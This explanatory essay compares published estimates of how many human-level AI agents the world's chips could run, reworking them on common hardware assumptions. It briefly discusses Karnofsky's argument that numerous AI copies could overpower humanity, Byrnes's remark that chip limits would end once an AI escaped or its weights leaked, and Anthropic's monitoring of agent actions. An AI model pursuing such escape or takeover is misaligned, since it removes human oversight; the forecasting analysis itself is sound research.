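Carl Shulman, an AI forecasting researcher, has suggested that people would also benefit from far more training than they get. The Chinchilla scaling law is a rule of thumb that language models should train on about 20 tokens of text for each weight. Treating each of the brain's 10^14 synapses as a weight gives 2 × 10^15 tokens, or about 6 million years of experience at ten tokens a second. People die long before then, so the brain had to evolve to work with a few decades of experience.

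Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is the main explanation. He thinks the brain stores much less than its number of synapses suggests, and that its learning algorithm is too different from a language model's for the rule to apply. His lower estimate of storage doesn't fully answer Shulman, because the rule still gives about 6,000 years for a brain with 100 billion one-byte weights.

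Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate how much arithmetic it would take to train a human-level AI. A brain performing 10^15 operations a second would perform about 10^24 in thirty years, and that much computation would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She gave this approach 5% of the weight in her forecast, and multiplied the result by about 1,000 because she assumed machines would be less efficient than brains. She argued that existing networks already needed more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and that if such a training run worked, companies could have afforded it years earlier.

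In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes replies that nobody could have run an algorithm before it was discovered. He also expects an AI that learns as a brain does to need about as little data as a brain. At its full specified speed, the reference stock could do 10^24 operations in about half a minute, or 1,000 times as many, to include Cotra's factor, in under nine hours. Real training would take longer because it can't be spread across every chip in the world. Byrnes estimates that it would take 140 days at about the speed used to train AlphaStar, an AI that DeepMind built to play the computer game StarCraft II.

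He goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*, guessing that a single gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. A card that could only just run the AI at human speed would take 20 years to give it a 20-year upbringing, so to finish sooner, the program would have to be efficient enough to run much faster on that card or learn from much less experience. He doesn't think the ratio matters much for regulation, because even if only a few companies could afford to train such an AI, somebody would eventually leak its weights, and others could then train it further with far less computing power.

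A brain-like design would remove the extra arithmetic, but each agent would still need its own weights. At Byrnes's limit of 100 gigabytes per agent, Nvidia's racks could hold about 8 million such agents, five times as many as if each agent had its own copy of Kimi K2.6.

No such system exists. Byrnes writes that researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations based on them are toys with no practical use. Until someone finds the algorithm, developers who want agents that keep learning will have to use language models and pay for the learning separately.

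## How large a population do the estimates give, and why do they disagree?

Most published estimates lie between about a hundred thousand and several hundred million human-speed agents, though some are in the thousands and others reach the billions or trillions. Much of the disagreement comes from how much hardware each estimate includes. Some are based on the chips that one company used to train its AI, others on a share of that company's chips in a future year, and others on most or all of the chips in the world.

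### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower them through sheer numbers. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

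He adapted both inputs from Cotra's forecasting report, and supposed that the AI would arrive around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 FLOP, and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

One copy could run for 317 million years, or 317 million copies for one year.

Karnofsky's result assumes a training run far larger than any so far. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for an actual run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a two-thousandth of his figure. With that much compute, the same formula gives about 160,000 copies running for a year at 10^14 FLOP/s each, or 16,000 at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, though it had little data from after early 2025. If that growth continued, the largest run by September 2026 would use enough compute for 630,000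 to 790,000 copies for a year at 10^14 FLOP/s.

The reference stock of 16 million H100e would need a year to do 10^30 operations at its full specified speed. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could therefore support, at full speed, about as many such agents as Karnofsky estimates for one developer in 2036. His argument about numbers may hold up better than his example, but only if someone can use most of the world's chips.

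"For a year each" also doesn't specify how many copies would run at once. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at a time. With the real training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, they could run about 580,000.

### One developer's chips

Stewart Hunter and Taylor wrote *Counting AGIs* as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. Like Karnofsky, they suppose that a developer runs its AI on the chips that trained it, but they count copies running at once. They take projections of the largest feasible training run for each year, made with Epoch AI's code, and divide them by 100 days. For 2026:

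9.7 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s

They then try four ways of estimating what one agent needs.

| Assumption about one agent | Population |
|---|---|
| Running cost stays in proportion to training, as for GPT-3 or GPT-4 | 7,800 to 5.9 million |
| Running cost stays at GPT-4's level | 31 million in 2026, 6.1 billion in 2030 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, as for a brain | 112,000 in 2026, 22 million in 2030 |
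| H100s run a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 20 million to 225 million in 2030 |

They like the proportional method least because they see no reason for the ratio to stay the same. The last row has a range because estimates of how fast a person works vary from 1.2 tokens a second, which is typing speed, to 13 tokens a second, which is a generous allowance for thinking, speaking and writing.

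The flat-cost and brain methods use the same chips in 2026, but their results differ by a factor of about 280. The flat-cost method starts from ChatGPT's traffic in 2024, about 9 million tokens a second. That equals the output of 675,000 people at 13 tokens a second each, and the method scales this number up with the size of training runs. In effect, it gives each agent about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what GPT-4 needed. GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs, so the method assumes that a model that could do them would need no more computation to run than GPT-4 did.

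Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the main argument for this assumption in 2024. OpenAI had charged less per token for GPT-4 than for GPT-3 at its launch, because better methods had made up for the larger model. He expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after AGI. Steady prices per token would not be enough to support that many, though, if agents need many more tokens to do a person's work.

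Stewart Hunter and Taylor correct for this using "capabilities per token". If a model needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person, their chip-based estimate for 2030 drops from 49.5 million to 49,500. Their formula has the correction on the wrong side, but their tables apply it correctly. The correction makes less sense for the brain method, because 10^15 FLOP/s is supposed to cover everything the agent has to do.

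They also average their results for 2025 to 2035 and get 2.8 billion agents, or 61 million without the most extreme results. Their projected computing power grows about 5,000-fold over that period, so the average doesn't describe any actual year, and they advise readers to choose a year instead. Overall, they estimate a population of tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

Two other well-known estimates are also based on the chips used for training. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, calculated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says the number of copies matches the size of computing clusters projected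 for about 2027.

The compute forecast from AI 2027, published in April 2025, uses a smaller share of a larger stock of chips. It assumes that the leading company has about 7 million H100e in early 2027 and uses 6% of them to run 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each producing 230 tokens a second. If a person thinks 10 words a second, each copy is about 17 times as fast as a person, and the 300,000 copies equal about 5 million human-speed agents. By the end of 2027, the forecast has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 19 million human-speed agents. Its summary instead gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed, which would equal 50 million human-speed agents.

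The company in the forecast could run many more copies but chooses not to, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments. Once there are enough researchers, extra ones mostly wait for results. By late 2027, the company therefore uses 35% of its computing power for experiments and still only 6% to run the researchers.

The forecast has been fairly accurate about the world's hardware. It predicted 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, between the 16 million that were probably running and the 20 million sold. Its population figures are less secure because it assumes purpose-built chips with twice the memory speed of an H100 for the same arithmetic, and because it converts tokens to human work by thinking speed. At 94 tokens a second, the median implied by Denain and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI, the 300,000 copies would do the work of only about 730,000 people working at the same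 time.

### Estimates for the whole world

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that almost as soon as AGI exists, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of agents at human speed. Elsewhere, he says he would divide all the world's computing power, including home PCs, by 10^14 FLOP/s. By that method, the reference stock could run 320 million agents if the chips ran at their full specified speed, or 95 million if they ran at 30% of it.

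He also thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, so he may not be claiming that the chips of 2025 would be enough. His revised memory limit suggests they wouldn't be, since at 100 gigabytes per agent the reference stock could hold about 16 million agents. If the chips' memory tripled every year, as their computing power did in 2025, they could hold 300 million in a little under three years. Gaming PCs would add to the total before then if an agent fits on one graphics card, but few cards have more than 32 gigabytes.

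The blog 01.me arrived at a much smaller number in March 2026, 6.8 million "digital employees". It starts from a world stock of 6 million Nvidia H200s and assumes that 60% of them run models for users. A server with eight H200s produces 3,000 tokens a second at its peak, but companies keep half of that in reserve for busy periods. Each employee writes 100 tokens a second:

3.6 million chips ÷ 8 × 1,500 ÷ 100 ≈ 6.8 million employees

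The estimate assumes too few chips. Its 6 million H200s count as 6 million H100e, while Epoch AI's figure is 16 million. With 16 million, the same method gives 18 million employees, or 30 million if every chip runs agents. The method also assumes that reading takes no compute because the KV cache stores the text, which is roughly true for text the agent has read before but not for new text.

The blog checks its result against revenue and electricity, but the two checks add little independent evidence. AI companies' annual revenue of about $90 billion would pay for 5 to 11 million employees at the token prices of leading models. It would pay for 310 million at the price of DeepSeek V3.2, a cheap open model, so the result depends mostly on which model customers buy. For electricity, the blog allows 650 watts per employee and finds enough power for 15.4 million. But 650 watts is about what half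 an H200 needs, including its share of the server and cooling, and the chip calculation already assumed half a chip per employee.

Denain and colleagues' 7 million digital workers equal only 2.3 million agents running at once, on the roughly 480,000 H100e that OpenAI used for inference. Their figure therefore doesn't confirm the blog's similar estimate of 6.8 million employees. If those employees worked around the clock, they would do as many hours of work as 28 million people with 40-hour weeks.

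One agent may also be worth much more or less than one person, depending on the work. 01.me suggests that agents produce 10 to 100 times as much code or text as a person, but gives no measurement. They do worse with ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, the best agent succeeded about as often as people (72.7% against 72.4%), but agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

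### The same chips for every estimate

Most of the disagreement disappears when every method uses the same hardware. The table applies each method to the reference stock. For methods that start from operations per second, the calculation uses 30% of the chips' specified speed.

| Method | Human-speed agents per H100e | Agents on 16 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart Hunter and Taylor, brain | 0.6 | 9.5 million |
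| 01.me | 1.9 | 30 million |
| Denain and colleagues | 4.9 | 78 million |
| Cold Takes and Byrnes, 10^14 FLOP/s | 5.9 | 95 million |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | 13 | 210 million |
| Stewart Hunter and Taylor, flat cost | 165 | 2.6 billion |

Karnofsky's published figure is nearly 3,000 times the brain-based figure for 2026. If both are calculated for the same chips, the difference is only tenfold, because one uses 10^14 FLOP/s and the other uses 10^15. Excluding the flat-cost method, the results are within a factor of about 22 of each other.

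The agreement is partly misleading, because the methods leave out many of the same things. None of them includes the extra computing resources that an agent based on a language model would need to learn continuously, and none includes the most demanding brain estimates. The next table compares the brain estimates with the limits from token supply and memory, all for the reference stock. The memory figures are twice those for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, because the whole stock probably has about twice as much memory as those racks. The token figures are for long texts with caching, and allow for the uncertain performance of other chips.

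| Limit | What one agent needs | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, low brain estimate | 10^14 FLOP/s | 95 million |
| Arithmetic, Carlsmith's estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 9.5 million |
| Arithmetic, high brain estimate | 10^17 FLOP/s | 95,000 |
| Token supply, light use | 28 tokens a second | 55 to 120 million |
| Token supply, heavy use | 278 tokens a second | 5 to 12 million |
| Memory, notes and shared weights | 4.5 GB | 340 million |
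| Memory, personal adapter and text | 24.5 GB | 64 million |
| Memory, brain-like store | 100 GB | 16 million |
| Memory, private copy of a trillion weights | 500 GB | 3.2 million |
| Memory, private copy always ready to train | 16,000 GB | 100,000 |

The possible population depends on which resource runs out first, and that varies with the agents' design. The token supply limits language-model agents that keep notes to between 5 million and 120 million. Memory limits agents that each have a private copy of a trillion-weight model to about 3 million.

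For a brain-like agent that needs 100 gigabytes, the tenfold disagreement between Byrnes and Carlsmith changes the population by less than a factor of two. At 10^14 FLOP/s, memory limits the population to 16 million, while at 10^15 FLOP/s, arithmetic limits it to 9.5 million. The brain estimates assume 30% utilisation, which may be too high. If Cannell is right that a GPU would waste most of its multiplications on missing connections, a brain-like program would get much less useful work out of each chip.

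### Which assumptions matter most

Ranked by how far each can move the answer while the others stay fixed, the assumptions are:

| Assumption | Range | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that match a brain | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 10,000-fold |
| Memory that each agent needs for learning | Notes to private weights always ready to train | 3,400-fold |
| Hardware counted | Chips for one large training run to the reference stock | 160-fold |
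| Length of text, without caching | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 40-fold |
| Tokens that match a person's work | 8.3 to 278 a second | 33-fold |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 6-fold |
| Working hours | 40 or 168 a week | 4-fold |
| Delay before sold chips are running | One or two quarters | 1.3-fold |

The effects can't all be multiplied together. The brain estimate doesn't affect how many copies of Kimi K2.6 a rack can run, and text length doesn't matter for a program that works like a brain. Some effects are also smaller in practice, because caching reduces the computing resources that long texts need and learning in shifts saves memory.

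For agents based on language models, the population estimate therefore depends most on how they learn, and next on whose chips they run on. For brain-like agents, it depends most on the estimate of the brain's computation. Better counts of the world's chips would hardly help, because an error of a third in the count matters little compared with any of these factors.

The estimates also differ because they are for different dates, and the chips in operation had probably reached twice the reference stock by the end of September 2026. In a 2023 report on how quickly AI might improve, Davidson imagined an extreme case in which AI researchers used 10^36 FLOP in a year, enough to run 3 trillion agents at 10^16 FLOP/s each. That is a million times what the reference stock could do in a year at full speed.

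### Whose chips should count?

Stewart Hunter and Taylor count only the chips that trained the AI, because competition between companies or government secrecy could make other machines unavailable. They would multiply their population estimate by the number of projects that reach AGI, perhaps two to four, and double it if the developer stopped training new models.

Even for a single developer, the training-run method's estimate is probably much too low. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, which at 30% utilisation is about 10^21 FLOP/s. The training-run method gives 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s for that year, about 37 times lower. At 10^15 FLOP/s per agent, OpenAI's chips could have run about a million agents, compared with 28,000 by the training-run method. Part of the gap is because training usually uses 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 is half as fast as on 8-bit numbers. A more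 important reason is that one training run uses only some of a company's chips. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI used about 40% of its computing power in 2024 for training runs of all kinds, and the rest mainly to serve customers and generate training data.

In the discussion of *Counting AGIs*, Byrnes objects to counting only one developer's chips. He imagines that one company's AI can do any remote job as well as a highly skilled person. That company would earn far more from each rented chip than other customers could, so it could outbid them and use the profits to rent more. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run human-level agents whichever company won.

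His argument works only if an agent needs few chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, one agent takes about 1.7 H100e, which would cost $3.30 an hour at the $1.95 per H100e-hour that Anthropic paid in 2024. A company that sold the agent's work for $20 an hour could pay several times the normal rent. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the agent would take 168 H100e and cost about $330 an hour. The company could then outbid other users for chips only if the agent's work was unusually valuable, so most chips would stay in their current uses.

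Another commenter replied that money would not come in that quickly. Customers must decide to buy the agents' work, and cloud companies have contracts with their existing users, so the developer might get only a small fraction of the world's chips in the first round of bidding. Byrnes accepted that there could be such a period, but said it would end once the AI escaped, someone stole or leaked its software, another company built its own version, or the developer had the money and contracts to expand. He doubted that anything the developer did in those months would make much difference to what came after.

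Stewart Hunter and Taylor thought a technical plateau, a government pause or a war over Taiwan could hold AI at about human level for years. Byrnes answered that most of these would stop people from building better AI, but not from running the AI they already had on their existing chips. A war might even give governments more reason to steal the software. The pair replied that a barely human-level AI would be less able to escape than a far more capable one, and that a pause might stop rivals just short of AGI. Byrnes conceded that voluntary restraint by AI companies could help, but thought less cautious companies might catch up within a few months.

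The market in 2026 mostly supports Byrnes's view that rivals would give up their chips. xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Google supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was reportedly doubling its spending on computing, from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. The price of renting GPUs had risen by about 30% that year, which is consistent with buyers bidding against one another.

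But the owners could still refuse to rent out their chips. Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and two of them, Google and Meta, run their own frontier laboratories. A company might rent chips to a rival that sells a better coding assistant, but refuse one whose AI could replace its whole business. Epoch AI also notes that long-term contracts cover much of the capacity that the leading laboratories don't use, although a laboratory can sometimes buy out the current user.

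The estimate also depends on how quickly a developer could get more chips. Anthropic had about 7% of the reference stock in December 2025. Even if it doubled its chips every quarter, it would need almost a year to reach 16 million H100e, and by then the world would have many more. A developer's own chips are therefore the better count for the first few months. After a year or so, a large share of the world's chips seems more realistic, provided each agent is cheap enough to run. If the software leaked, contracts would matter much less, because chip owners could run it without dealing with the developer.

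### How many agents are running now?

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This is one of the few published counts of agents running at once. Anthropic supplied the figure, which leaves out agents on its other platforms and all those run by its customers.

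Anthropic found no area of the measured work in which these agents worked fully autonomously. It rated its Claude models as leading 26% of its AI research and development, meaning they could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

A monitoring system checked every action before an agent took it, and analysed more than a billion decisions that month. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about one decision every 80 seconds. An agent running at ordinary speeds takes roughly 19 seconds to write an answer and wait for a tool. The agents may have spent much of their time on slower jobs or waiting for people, or one "decision" may cover several steps, so a count of open sessions could overstate how much work is going on.

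The 30,000 internal agents are also a poor guide to how many Anthropic could run. Under the token limits in the table above, the chips it had in December 2025 could support between 400,000 and 9 million agents working with long texts. The internal agents would take up at most about 8% of that capacity, and probably less by August, when the company had more chips. The rest had other uses, such as serving customers and training new models.

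AI 2027 expected the leading company to have 300,000 AI researchers by early 2027, each working at 230 tokens a second. That is ten times as many agents as Anthropic ran. Anthropic did not report its agents' speed, but at an ordinary 30 tokens a second, they would together produce about 1/77 as many tokens as the forecast's AI researchers.

Worldwide traffic gives a very rough idea of how much work AI already does. If all providers together generate about 560 million output tokens a second, that would match the output of 2 million agents with heavy token use, or 20 million with light use. But much of this output answers people's separate questions rather than doing sustained work on one project.
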